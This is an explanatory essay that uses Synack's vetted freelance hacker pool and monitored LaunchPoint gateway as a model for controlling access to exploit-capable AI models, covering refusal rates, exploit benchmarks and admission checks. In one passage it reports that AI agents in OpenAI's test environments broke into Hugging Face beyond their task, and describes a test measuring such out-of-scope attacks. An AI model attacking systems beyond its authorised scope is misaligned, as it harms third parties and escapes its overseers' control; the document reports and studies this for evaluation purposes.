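# Synack's vetted researchers and monitored gateway as a model for access to exploit-capable AI

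## Synack's service and why AI developers restrict hacking tools

Synack is an American security-testing company. Businesses and government agencies pay it to have freelance hackers attack their computer systems and to report the weaknesses the hackers find. Synack says its pool of freelancers, the Synack Red Team, has over 1,500 people. Freelancers get access only after they pass vetting checks, and Synack routes their testing through a company computer that records what they do.

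In 2026 AI developers faced a problem much like that of Synack's customers. The newest AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and outside security researchers want to use those models for defence. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, have limited their most permissive or most capable versions to people and organisations they have vetted.

### Hacking with permission

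An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not allow. If a shop's back door has a loose latch, the latch is the flaw and slipping it with a bank card is the exploit. A flaw alone proves little, because many loose latches sit in front of a second, locked door. The shopkeeper cannot know whether this one is worth fixing tonight until somebody reaches the stockroom.

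In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system hires someone to try to break into it and report the results. A bug bounty is a standing offer of a reward to anyone who shows the owner a way in. In both cases the tester must stay within a scope, which is the set of systems and methods the owner has authorised. Testing any other system, or using any other method, is an unauthorised break-in.

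That boundary matters legally for software testers. Synack warns its researchers that anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may apply to their work. It tells them that following the rules will "reduce the risk" of a lawsuit, but it does not promise that nobody will sue.

### Synack and its three parties

Jay Kaplan and Mark Kuhr worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-spying agency, before they founded Synack in 2013. Kaplan trained as a hacker there, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Jay Kaplan*. He worked on the offensive side, studying vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) to support intelligence operations. He told eWeek that the agency had taught him how much talented, motivated people achieve when they are in the same room, and that Synack was doing something similar. By April 2014 the company had about 15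 staff, "hundreds" of freelancers and $7.5 million in new investment, as Lev-Ram reported in *For crowdsourced security startup, a carrot and a hack* (2014).

Demand was easy to find. In a Stanford lecture excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Ominous Threats Create Opportunities* (2016), Kaplan listed recent break-ins at Target, Anthem, Sony and JPMorgan Chase. Bug bounties already existed, and Google was running one, but Kaplan told Lev-Ram that most companies had neither the desire nor the know-how to deal publicly with security specialists from all over the world. Their reluctance is understandable, because a bounty invites strangers to attack, and a company cannot easily tell which of them want a reward and which want to steal something.

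Kaplan put the worry more bluntly in another part of the lecture, Stanford eCorner's *In Hackers We Trust* (2016): "How the hell do you trust a hacker, right?" The founders had asked possible customers and people at the NSA whether the idea was feasible. The answer was yes, provided they dealt with what crowdsourcing would mean for a business. Kaplan listed five problems:

- **Trust.** Synack added background and identity checks, which it had to run in 40 countries with help from outside firms, and tests of skill.
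- **Scale.** Skilled people were scarce, so the company automated the simpler attacks.
- **Management.** Researchers file their findings, and customers read them, on one web platform.
- **Engagement.** Researchers earn money only when they find something, and they earn more when it would hurt the customer more. The largest single payment at that point was $25,000.
- **Intelligence.** Synack needed to know what its researchers were doing from day to day.

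Kaplan's reason for tracking researchers' activity was partly commercial. Synack charged customers a flat subscription whatever the researchers found. As a customer's systems grow more secure, the customer gets fewer reports for the same money and may start to wonder whether anyone is still testing. Synack could use the activity record to show that testing continued. Stanford eCorner's introduction to the clip also lists this tracking among the safeguards against untrustworthy hackers, so from early on the record served to monitor researchers as well as reassure customers.

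As Synack describes its terms, the customer supplies the scope and decides whether a researcher may ever publish a finding. The customer does not set or award payments, and can message researchers only through Synack's platform. Synack does not tell the customer who the researchers are without their consent, unless the law requires it or someone is investigating a possible breach of the rules.

Synack chooses who gets access to which target, sets the price of each finding and pays it. It has also agreed, subject to conditions, to cover a researcher if a third party brings a claim because the customer gave the wrong scope, for example by listing a server by mistake. This clause doesn't cover researchers who attack targets outside the scope they were given.

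Synack's researchers are independent contractors who must follow the rules for each target and meet a minimum level of output every year. They may end up working for nothing, because Synack pays whoever finds a flaw first, except in the first hours after a target opens, when it pays for the best report of each flaw. The average payment was $600 to $900 in 2020. To reduce the risk of unpaid work, Synack also offers "missions", small fixed-price jobs such as checking for default passwords, which pay $25 to $50.

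Synack does not run public bounties that pay, saying they could create incentives that "encourage, or cover for, less than ethical hacking". An open bounty can provide cover because an intruder who is caught can claim to have been hunting for the reward. Outsiders don't have that excuse when the work is limited to a closed pool of researchers.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

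AI developers meet that excuse in almost any request for an exploit. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI's August announcement of wider access for security professionals, gives a good example. A user asks for a Mac program that gets past the prompts of Keychain, the system's password store, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so whoever can read them can often get into the accounts. A tester hired to find out what a stolen office laptop would give away has a use for this program, but so does a laptop thief, and both could make the request in exactly the same words.

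Security work of this kind is dual-use, meaning it looks the same whether a defender or an attacker does it. A developer who knows nothing about who sent a request can only answer both groups or refuse both. Developers have refused by default, and many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

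The refusals come from two places. OpenAI runs a screening system around the model, which can block a request. The model has also learned in training to decline some requests by itself. OpenAI measured the effect on an internal set of advanced requests, involving things like bypassing a login or raising a user's privileges:

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, with screening | 1.5% |
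| GPT-5.6 Sol without screening, for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Switching off the screening gained half a percentage point, so nearly all refusals of these requests come from the model itself. To serve a trusted customer, a developer therefore has to train a second, more compliant model and keep everyone else from using it, because removing a filter would change little.

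OpenAI wrote the test and focused it on the riskiest kinds of work, so the 1.5% figure is weak evidence of how often the general model helps with ordinary defensive jobs. The test also measures whether the model responds, not whether the exploit works.

Refusing everyone also keeps useful tools from defenders. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. His testimonial appeared in a product announcement, so OpenAI had reason to choose a favorable one. It does fit OpenAI's wider argument that attackers will get tools like these anyway and defenders should have them first. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as shifting its focus from what models may do to who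 may use them. Synack had made roughly the same choice about human hackers more than a decade earlier.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic held it back from general release. It gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

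Anthropic was most concerned about what the model could do after finding flaws, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The model could turn the flaws into "primitives", small building blocks of an attack, and then join those into a complete attack.

Two flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber later found in Chrome show what such joining involves. In the first, the part of the browser that runs web pages' code skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the browser could wrongly treat the position as inside the list and skip its usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to something else, which is one primitive. The damage would have been confined to a walled-off area of memory, and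 getting out of it took the second flaw. Google has fixed the first flaw.

Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit in most tests, but it succeeded often enough to matter. The ExploitGym benchmark gives an AI agent an input that triggers a real flaw and asks it to build a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on flaws that had already been fixed, but whose fixes many users had not yet installed. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, though fewer, when the company switched off their safeguards. The public models therefore have the same ability to a lesser degree, and their safeguards restrict it.

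GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. OpenAI offered it first to a small group of approved customers in the offensive-testing tier of Daybreak, its access programme for security work, and planned to extend it to the whole tier within weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were new. Each could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. In July, the same kind of study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many.

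OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the Linux work cost $1.2 million in model usage, or roughly $1,270 per flaw, and that the run also produced patches. Defenders have to get all 948 flaws patched, because an attacker who already has an account on the machine needs only one that is still open.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model with this rating, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without step-by-step direction. That overview covers GPT-6 Astra, the broadly deployed general model on which OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two models broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.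 In OpenAI's own tests, neither got past the fully hardened targets. These results suggest that approved customers benefit in good part from fewer refusals, more than from much greater capability. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld its stronger model from the public in April.

Synack's founders did not have to plan for AI agents that attack systems without being told to. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments did this when they broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, while pursuing a task that OpenAI had set them. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's launch announcement, therefore emphasizes that the model stays within the scope researchers set.

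OpenAI built a test around the incident. It gives the model a difficult assignment next to services that are deliberately easy to break into, and counts any attack on those services as a violation. GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in none once OpenAI added safety instructions. This is an unusual thing to measure in a tool, and it matters here because the model can go out of scope without its user directing it to.

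Synack gives researchers access to targets that its customers have agreed to let them attack. An AI developer instead gives researchers an exploit-capable tool, a model or agent that can find flaws and produce working exploits, and they could use the resulting exploits anywhere. The question is whether a developer can hand such tools to outsiders at acceptable risk by admitting them selectively and recording what they do. The risk is acceptable, roughly, if the expected harm from bad admissions, stolen accounts and agents that leave their scope is smaller than the harm defenders prevent by using the tools.

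## What Synack's admission checks establish

Admitting people selectively lowers the risk only if the checks can tell safe applicants from dangerous ones. Some checks address whether applicants are who they say they are, while others address their competence or their recorded past conduct. Customers most want to know what an applicant intends to do once they have access, but Synack has no way to look that up.

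Synack lists five steps: a résumé review, a technical assessment, a background and identity check, a behavioural interview, and onboarding with training. The company's accounts of the process vary a little. Its page on Synack Red Team "pathways", which are faster routes into the pool, puts the interview before the background check and adds a wait list after the résumé review. In *What CREST Means for Your Next Synack Engagement* (2026), Ryan Rutan, who runs the researcher community, also counts an "ongoing performance review" as part of the five-step process. That review can happen only after a researcher starts work, so it belongs to supervision rather than admission.

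### The résumé and the hacking test

Applicants must use their legal name. Synack asks them to list certificates, conference talks, social profiles and any CVEs (numbered entries in a public catalogue of software flaws) they found, all of which must be publicly verifiable. A reviewer can look up a CVE and see who was credited, so it is better evidence than a claim to be "passionate about security". But the catalogue credits a name or an online handle, so until someone checks the applicant's identity, the record might belong to someone else.

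The technical assessment is the most direct of the five steps, because applicants have to demonstrate the skill Synack is testing for. Kaplan said in 2016 that applicants sat a practical exam and a written one. Synack now uses a private capture-the-flag contest on Hack The Box, a site where people practise breaking into computers set up for the purpose. Applicants have to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that the break-in worked.

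The idea goes back to the company's early days. *Computer system for distributed discovery of vulnerabilities in applications* (Kaplan and Kuhr, 2015), a patent filed in 2014, describes keeping a networked system with known flaws for testing applicants. The company gives the applicant the system's address, and perhaps some or all of a login, and asks them to find a way in. The examiner already knows the flaws, so marking is easy, and applicants don't touch customers' systems before Synack has finished checking them. The patent is weak evidence of Synack's actual practice, since it describes only what the company might do, but the Hack The Box contest follows the same plan on another company's machines.

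In *From 14-Year-Old Bug Hunter to Level 5 SRT Hero*, an episode of Synack's podcast WE'RE IN!, Sayaan Alam, who joined in 2021, remembered about six of these exercises. Solving six labs is decent evidence of competence but no evidence of honesty, since a dishonest person with the same skills could also solve them. Rutan made much the same point on Synack's blog, writing that a skills assessment can only determine whether a person is capable of a task. He added, borrowing from the business writer Simon Sinek, that there are many ways to measure performance and far fewer to measure trustworthiness.

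Synack also does not explain on its recruitment pages how it makes sure that the applicant, and not a more skilled friend, solved the labs.

### Skipping steps with a certificate or a referral

Applicants with certain outside qualifications can skip some of this. Synack publishes a long list of them, and a few entries give the flavour:

| Route | Résumé review | Wait list | Technical review |
|---|---|---|---|
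| OSCE³, an advanced certificate from the training company OffSec | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped for websites and servers |
| OSCP, a more basic OffSec certificate | Skipped | Priority | Skipped for websites and servers |
| CREST Certified Tester – Infrastructure | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped for servers only |
| Hack The Box's certificate in attacking AI systems | Required | Required | Skipped for AI only; applicant must also qualify in websites or servers |
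| Referral by one of the members Synack honours as "Envoys" | Skipped | Priority | Depends on résumé and experience |
| Referral by another member at level 3 or above | Priority | Required | Required |

Every pathway includes the interview and the background and identity check. Requiring these of everyone seems sensible, because an examining body can vouch for someone's skill as well as Synack can, and perhaps better, but has no particular reason to know whether they have a criminal record.

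Rutan presents certificates from CREST, a non-profit that sets standards for security testers, as a second, independent layer on top of Synack's checks. He is right that they are independent, which matters because, as he concedes, a company that calls its testers vetted usually means that it "ran its own screening, trusted its own judgment" and hoped customers would trust it too. By his own account, though, the certificate shows that someone has measured the researcher against a consistent standard and found them capable. It therefore adds a second opinion on competence, for which Synack already had strong evidence.

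Referrals can provide evidence about conduct that no exam or court record would pick up. A colleague may have watched the applicant work for years and may know whether they kept clients' secrets. The value of that evidence depends on what the referrer stands to lose by being wrong, and Synack does not mention any penalty for recommending someone who later misbehaves.

### Identity and background

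Synack says the background and identity check confirms "a clear background and identification", and that customers require this before anyone works on their targets. The other safeguards depend on the identity check, because without it a criminal-records search might run on the wrong person, and someone Synack had removed could apply again.

Synack gives few details of its background checks. According to Synack's *Candidate Privacy Notice* (2025), outside firms may supply information on an applicant's right to work, criminal record and work history, the last two only as far as local law permits. The notice covers contractor as well as employee positions, so it probably applies to the Synack Red Team, whose members are contractors, although it does not name the team.

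For comparison, the British standard BS7858, which many private employers use for screening, is quite specific. According to NPSA's *Employment Screening*, a guide from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, it requires:

- proof of identity and address
- details of education and employment
- a criminal records check and a financial check
- at least three years of history, with no unverified gap longer than 31 days.

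Synack may do all of this or more, but an outsider can't tell, because the company does not publish how many years its checks cover, whether they include debts, or what would disqualify someone. Its competitor HackerOne is somewhat more open. *Background Checks*, its help page for hackers, names Checkr as the firm that runs the criminal checks and explains the process to applicants. Customers can't tell how thorough the checks are from the vendor's name either, but it gives them a starting point for questions.

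Background checks are harder because Synack recruits in so many countries, more than 80 by its own account, up from 40 in 2016. Each country has its own rules about who may see a criminal record. *Employment Screening*, a page from CPNI, the British agency that preceded NPSA, offers employers a guide to obtaining records in 64 countries, so even a government's guide does not cover everywhere Synack recruits. Two researchers can therefore both pass a background check even if Synack's contractor received a full police record for one and almost nothing for the other.

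Even where the records are good, a clean result shows only that the search found no offence recorded under that name in the places searched. Somebody who has broken into companies for years without getting caught has the same clean record as somebody who has never tried. A criminal-records check also has hardly any years to search when the applicant is very young. Alam was 16 or 17 when he applied, and Synack made an exception to its rule against admitting people under 18. By his account it worked out very well, and he is now at the top level of the pool.

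A government security clearance can fill part of this gap for researchers who hold one. Rutan says Synack uses a clearance as a starting point for trust, particularly for US federal targets that require it, but he acknowledges that not everyone can get one or wants one. For everyone else, Synack has the pathways programme, which relies mostly on certificates as evidence of skill.

### The interview and the training

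Behavioural interviewers usually ask how applicants acted in past situations, on the theory that people tend to behave the same way again. Synack says it uses its interview to assess how the applicant would fit the team, collect "required declarations" and answer questions. Alam's 2021 interview was automated. The podcast's host, a Synack employee, said the process had changed somewhat over the years, and Synack now calls the step a personal interview.

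An interviewer can catch applicants who are careless, hostile, or unable to explain the work on their résumés. The interview is also the only step at which Synack might ask about intent, but someone planning a theft has every reason to answer as an honest person would. Signed declarations may still be useful later, because if a researcher has signed a false one, Synack has a reason to remove them without proving that they attacked anyone.

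During onboarding, researchers learn the platform, the tools and the rules of engagement, which are the limits on how they may test a target. Onboarding doesn't appear to screen anyone out, but it makes accidents less likely and prevents researchers from using ignorance of the rules as an excuse. Alam said Synack was stricter than other platforms about reports and communication, and that the rules seemed hard until he got used to them.

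Researchers also accept a contract, which Synack's *Terms Of Use* describes as a "separate and confidential Researcher Agreement". Outsiders therefore cannot see what duties it imposes or what a researcher would owe for breaking them.

None of the five steps observes intent, and it's hard to see how one could. An intention to misuse access may not exist yet on the day of the interview. A researcher can pass every check honestly and later run into debt, fall out with the company or come under pressure from someone threatening their family. The checks rely on the inference that someone who has behaved acceptably, as far as the records show, will probably continue to do so. That inference is reasonable for most people, but it is weakest for a patient, skilled person who has kept their record clean because they expected it to be checked. Synack also monitors researchers after admission, so it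 doesn't rely on this inference alone.

### Country and citizenship rules

Synack's application form excludes anyone who lives or is located in a country or region under US export sanctions or trade restrictions, and gives Cuba, North Korea, Syria, Iran, Crimea, China and Russia as examples. It also excludes staff and contractors of rival bug-bounty companies.

The country rule is based on where applicants live, not their citizenship. As written, it would let a Russian citizen living in Lisbon apply but turn away a Canadian living in Moscow. This makes sense if the rule is meant to comply with sanctions law. It would be a very crude test of character, because it excludes every honest researcher in China and doesn't screen out dishonest researchers in permitted countries.

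Synack's recruitment for public-sector work is stricter. A posting on a job site for people with US security clearances required applicants to be citizens of a country in the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand) and to declare any second citizenship. Researchers with Secret or Top Secret clearances may get additional projects. The posting gave priority to people from military and government hacking jobs, and Synack said that many of its researchers were current government employees or active-duty military.

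Commercial customers can narrow the pool too. Synack has said that in special circumstances it can limit a test to researchers from the US or from the Five Eyes countries. Kaplan and Kuhr's earlier patent describes a similar system that lets customers choose among levels of trust and verification. Synack's vetting is therefore a minimum standard, and customers can ask for more.

A researcher's citizenship helps a customer judge what consequences the researcher would face for stealing. An American company can pursue a thief in London through the courts much more easily than one in a country that will not cooperate. Citizenship may also indicate which government could put pressure on a researcher, but it provides very little evidence of whether that person wants to steal anything.

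### The "fewer than 10%" figure

Synack often cites its acceptance rate as a sign of quality. Its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* gives a historical rate of "less than 10%". Rutan repeated the figure in April 2026, as did Synack (2026) in a June press release about CREST.

The figure is plausible. If it has held since the company started in 2013, a pool of over 1,500 people implies more than 15,000 applications, or well over a thousand a year. A company that recruits worldwide and pays for hacking could easily attract that many. But every version of the figure comes from Synack, and none includes the number of applicants, the period or the step at which people dropped out. CREST audits Synack as a company every three years, but Synack describes those audits as covering its methodology, data security and technical operations, and does not mention the admission of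 freelancers.

Without a breakdown of the rate, it's possible that the background check rejects almost nobody. Some applicants live in excluded countries, and others fail the hacking test. Some qualified applicants sit on the wait list, which Synack uses to match new researchers' skills and regions to customer demand, so the rate may partly reflect how much work there is. Synack also gives a reason that has little to do with crime: it wants people who will contribute without "excess noise", presumably meaning weak or pointless reports.

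Even if the figure is exactly right and every rejection was on the merits, we can infer little from it about how trustworthy the admitted people are. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, 990 from honest people and 10 from people who mean harm. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of Synack's applicants.

| Invented case | Honest admitted | Malicious admitted | Malicious share | Acceptance rate |
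|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 990 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
| 10% of each group pass a skills test | 99 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10% of the honest and 30% of the malicious pass | 99 | 3 | about 2.9% | 10.2% |
| The same test, then a background check that stops half of the malicious | 99 | 1.5 on average | about 1.5% | about 10% |

In the second row, the company rejects nine in ten applicants, but the pool it accepts is exactly as risky per person as the applicants were, just as it would be if the company had chosen by lottery. In the third row, the malicious applicants are more skilled than the honest ones, perhaps because they have had more practice, so the test almost triples their share. The background check then removes half of them, but their share of the pool is still higher than it was among the applicants.

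If a fraction *m* of malicious applicants and a fraction *h* of honest applicants pass a step, that step multiplies the ratio of malicious to honest people by *m*/*h*. The example starts with a ratio of 1 to 99. The skills test multiplies this by 0.30/0.10, giving 3 to 99, and the background check multiplies it by 0.5/1, giving 1.5 to 99. To bring the ratio back to 1 to 99, the background check would have to stop two-thirds of the malicious people who passed the test, without rejecting any honest ones.

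In this calculation, the acceptance rate does not affect the malicious share of those who pass. If the company made the test ten times harder for everybody, so that 1% of honest applicants and 3% of malicious ones passed, it could advertise an acceptance rate of about 1%, but the malicious share after the test would still be 2.9%.

It is unclear whether malicious applicants are more skilled than honest ones. Many may be opportunists who would fail a serious test, in which case *m* is smaller than *h* and the test makes the pool safer. The skills test also reduces the number of malicious people in every version of the example, from ten to three or one, which matters if each of them could do great damage. However, the ones who remain are the most capable. To judge the checks, a customer would need to know how many bad applicants each step catches and how many it misses. Synack probably doesn't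 know this either, because it can't count the ones it failed to detect.

### What members have to lose

Besides filtering applicants, vetting arguably changes how researchers behave once admitted. A researcher who has given a legal name and a verified identity document can't hide behind a username, and Synack's usual confidentiality towards customers need not protect them if they are investigated. Someone tempted to misbehave therefore has much more reason to hesitate than they would on an anonymous forum.

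Researchers who stole through Synack would also be giving up income, and for some of them a career. Synack says its best researchers can earn the average annual wage in most countries, or more. Fortune (2020) described a bug hunter named Wineberg who was good enough to turn professional and preferred Synack to other platforms. Alam says he has worked for Synack almost full-time since 2021 while studying for an engineering degree.

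They would also lose standing. Everyone starts at level one of five, and higher levels bring access to more targets. Synack displays its most successful researchers on a public page called the Acropolis. A useful side effect of the levels is that new members, who have the least to lose, can reach fewer targets, and Synack opens up more as they build a record worth protecting. That record also gives Synack evidence of how the person behaves with real access, which its admission checks could not provide.

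This is a good argument, and probably the best reason to think vetting works better than the invented example suggests, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone. Synack says most members work only a few hours a week. Losing that side income would hurt much less than losing a salary, and one stolen database might be worth more than years of that side income. The threat would also do little to deter a government agent who didn't join for the money, or a thief using a researcher's stolen login.

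The deterrent effect of a verified name depends most of all on detection. Synack can hold a researcher responsible only if it can tell that something went wrong and trace it to the right account. Researchers who expect nobody to notice have little reason to worry that Synack has their names on file.

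## How Synack's gateway controls and records testing

Synack detects misconduct mainly through a gateway called LaunchPoint, a computer placed between the researcher and the system under test so that traffic has to pass through it. Kaplan and Kuhr described the design in their 2015 patent, but Synack has since added to it, so its later product pages are better evidence of what LaunchPoint does now. Those pages are advertising, though, and nearly everything public about LaunchPoint comes from Synack or from a supplier quoting Synack's staff.

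### One test from start to finish

Suppose an airline wants Synack to test its booking website. The steps in this example come from the patent and from Synack's own descriptions.

The airline starts by defining the scope. In the patent, the customer and the testing company draw up a project record with a map or description of the machines and software to test. Synack now sells tests in standard sizes. A 14-day test can cover one large website with a login, one mobile app or up to 250 server addresses, and Synack has to approve the choice. Under the customer agreement that Synack updated in March 2026, the airline gives permission for the testing and promises that it has the legal right to do so. A gateway can't check that promise, so if the airline lists a server that belongs to a hotel partner, LaunchPoint will connect researchers to it unless somebody spots the mistake.

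Synack then runs an automated scan and opens the test to researchers. In a product guide, Synack says researchers get access only to targets that match skills they have demonstrated. A sample screen in a data sheet from Synack (2023) shows 63 researchers signed up and 1,431 hours of work, or about 23 hours each. Kaplan and Kuhr wrote that, to avoid bias, researchers typically wouldn't know whose systems they were attacking. This must be hard to arrange when the target is a website that shows its owner's name on every page, as an airline's does.

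Researchers begin work by signing in to LaunchPoint, which in its original form is a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that carries their traffic to Synack's gateway. The gateway then forwards the traffic to the target. In the patent, software on a separate management computer controls which researchers may connect to which customer and opens a connection only after steps such as the skills assessment and the assignment of a project. The gateway may be a temporary machine that the company starts on demand. For a testing company in Los Angeles, a target in New York and a researcher in Miami, the inventors suggested running the gateway in Atlanta or Miami, presumably to reduce delay.

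Kaplan and Kuhr also wrote that researchers typically cannot contact customers' networks at will. This is true of an internal system, such as a payroll server, that nobody can reach from the public internet. The airline can connect its internal network to Synack's by a private link, making LaunchPoint a researcher's only way in. But a booking site has to be open to anyone with a browser, so a researcher could disconnect from LaunchPoint and attack it over an ordinary internet connection.

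For public targets, Synack depends on researchers following a rule. Desmond writes in *Securing at the Rate of Innovation*, a post on Synack's blog, that every researcher must connect to a Synack workspace before testing. Synack could give researchers a reason to comply by refusing to pay for findings that don't appear in its recordings, but it doesn't say whether it checks findings against them.

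LaunchPoint traffic reaches the airline from a predictable range of IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. The airline's security staff can therefore tell a Synack researcher from a real attacker and set their firewall (a filter on incoming traffic) to let the test through. The range also makes it harder for attackers to use the test as cover, as they can with an open bounty, because an intruder from any other address can't plausibly claim to be part of it.

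Desmond goes further and writes that the address range shows researchers what they are allowed to test, so that customers can "rest easy". This seems mistaken, because the range identifies where the traffic comes from and doesn't limit where a researcher may send it.

Synack records the packets of data that travel over the connection while researchers work. Synack says this recording, called a packet capture, covers all testing and scanning by the Synack Red Team. It also uses the recordings to tell the customer which parts of the site researchers have tested and how long they spent.

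Suppose a researcher finds that the booking site's search box passes commands to the database behind it, a common flaw called SQL injection. The patent describes a report form with fields for the steps to reproduce the flaw, its impact, the code used and a suggested fix. Staff then try to repeat the attack by following the report or replaying the steps the gateway recorded. Today Synack's Vulnerability Operations team manually checks every finding, and the company removes duplicates before the customer sees anything. A successful repeat is strong evidence that the flaw is real, but it doesn't show what else the researcher did on the site.

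The researcher is then due a payment. In the patent, each type of flaw has a minimum and a maximum price, and a severity score from 0 to 10 sets the point between them. For one kind of SQL injection the inventors gave a range of $1,500 to $2,000. The score depends on four questions: whether an attacker needs a login, and whether the flaw affects the secrecy, the accuracy or the availability of data. If an attacker needs no login and can read many users' data but not change it, the sum is:

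- Impact = 10.41 × 0.66 ≈ 6.87
- Exploitability = 20 × 0.61 × 0.704 × 1.0 ≈ 8.59
- Score = (0.6 × 6.87 + 0.4 × 8.59 − 1.5) × 1.176 ≈ 7.1

The 1.176 comes from the public scoring standard that the patent follows. A score of 7.1 is 71% of the way up the scale, so the researcher earns $1,500 plus 71% of $500, or $1,855. If the attacker did need a login, the score would drop to 6.3 and the payment to $1,815. The type of flaw therefore affects the payment far more than the details of the case. The public standard has changed since 2015, so Synack has probably changed its formula too.

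Once the airline has fixed the search box, it can ask for a researcher to retry the attack and confirm that the fix works.

### Five functions of the gateway

In this story, LaunchPoint let researchers in, directed them to a target, recorded them, linked the recording to an account, and could have cut off their access. The public evidence is much better for some of these functions than for others.

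| Function | What Synack says it does now | What only the patent describes, as a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Granting access | Makes researchers sign in before testing; matches targets to demonstrated skills | Starts a temporary gateway near the researcher |
| Limiting access to the target | Keeps different customers' tests on separate networks | Watches for attempts to reach systems outside the scope |
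| Recording | Captures packets; tracks hours and the parts of the target tested | Logs web addresses, keystrokes and connection records |
| Attributing actions to a person | Uses individual logins and audit trails; keeps researchers' identities from customers | Judges from the traffic whether a researcher is competent and diligent |
| Stopping a test | Lets the customer pause a test with one button | No equivalent |

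Synack's claims about limiting access are its least substantial. In *Google Cloud VMware Engine enables Synack’s trusted security platform*, a post on Google Cloud's site, Drachnik quotes Todd Humes, Synack's director of infrastructure and security operations, as saying that the company divides its network into small segments so that a test for one customer cannot affect another. This would keep a test of the airline from affecting a bank, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a researcher with permission to test the airline's booking site from testing its loyalty-card site without permission.

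LaunchPoint may block traffic like that, but Synack doesn't say so. The patent describes only detecting it, which is weaker protection because the researcher may already have got in by the time anyone notices.

Even a strict block at the gateway would miss some attacks. A researcher who takes control of the booking server can use it to attack the payroll server on the same internal network. That attack travels between two of the airline's machines, so LaunchPoint carries only the researcher's instructions to the booking server. Synack would have to read and understand those instructions to detect the attack.

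Kaplan and Kuhr wrote in the patent that the monitoring "may include" a log of every web address the researcher sends to the target, the researcher's keystrokes, and connection records. Connection records note the two computers' addresses, the channel each one used and the type of connection. An investigator could use the keystrokes to see the commands a researcher typed, including ones that failed. Connection records would also be useful, and they take up far less space than the packets themselves.

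But patent lawyers use "may include" to cover optional features. Synack advertises packet capture and usage statistics in its data sheet and current feature list, but does not mention keystrokes. A customer who needs keystroke logs should ask for them in the contract.

Tracing an attack to an individual tester depends on logins. In its *Information Security Addendum*, which is part of its customer contracts, Synack promises a unique login for each user of its systems, no shared accounts and an audit trail of user actions. Because Synack keeps testers' identities from customers, the airline can use its own records to trace an attack only as far as Synack's address range. It has to rely on Synack to look up the account and report the result honestly, even if the result embarrasses Synack.

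If someone steals a researcher's login, the recordings will attribute the thief's actions to the researcher. In the same addendum, Synack requires a second proof of identity, besides the password, for remote access to its corporate network, but it doesn't say whether researchers need one for LaunchPoint.

A customer can pause a single test at any time, and Synack says it then shuts down all the infrastructure for that test and notifies the researchers within seconds. This helps if testing has slowed the booking site on a holiday weekend. It offers limited protection against a dishonest researcher, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong, the researcher may already have taken the data, and any program they have left on the server will keep running. The booking site also stays open to the public, so a banned researcher can still reach it from another connection, although they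 would then plainly be breaking in.

### Testing from Synack's own desktops

The original LaunchPoint controlled the connection but not the researcher's computer. If a researcher proved a flaw by downloading passenger records, those records ended up on a private laptop. Synack could record the download but could not make sure the researcher deleted the file.

In June 2019 Synack introduced LaunchPoint+, which gives researchers a managed workspace as well as a connection, according to the company's *Crowdsourced Security Testing that Puts Privacy First*. The workspace is a virtual desktop, a computer in a data centre that the researcher views and controls remotely. Researchers launch their attacks from this desktop, and any data they retrieve goes there too.

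Synack cited privacy law as its reason for the workspaces. Under the European Union's data-protection rules, a company can be fined up to 4% of its annual revenue, and it would have trouble justifying the presence of customer files on a freelancer's laptop. Synack first presented the workspaces as an option for cases that needed extra care, but by 2023 it was telling customers that researchers did all their testing in them.

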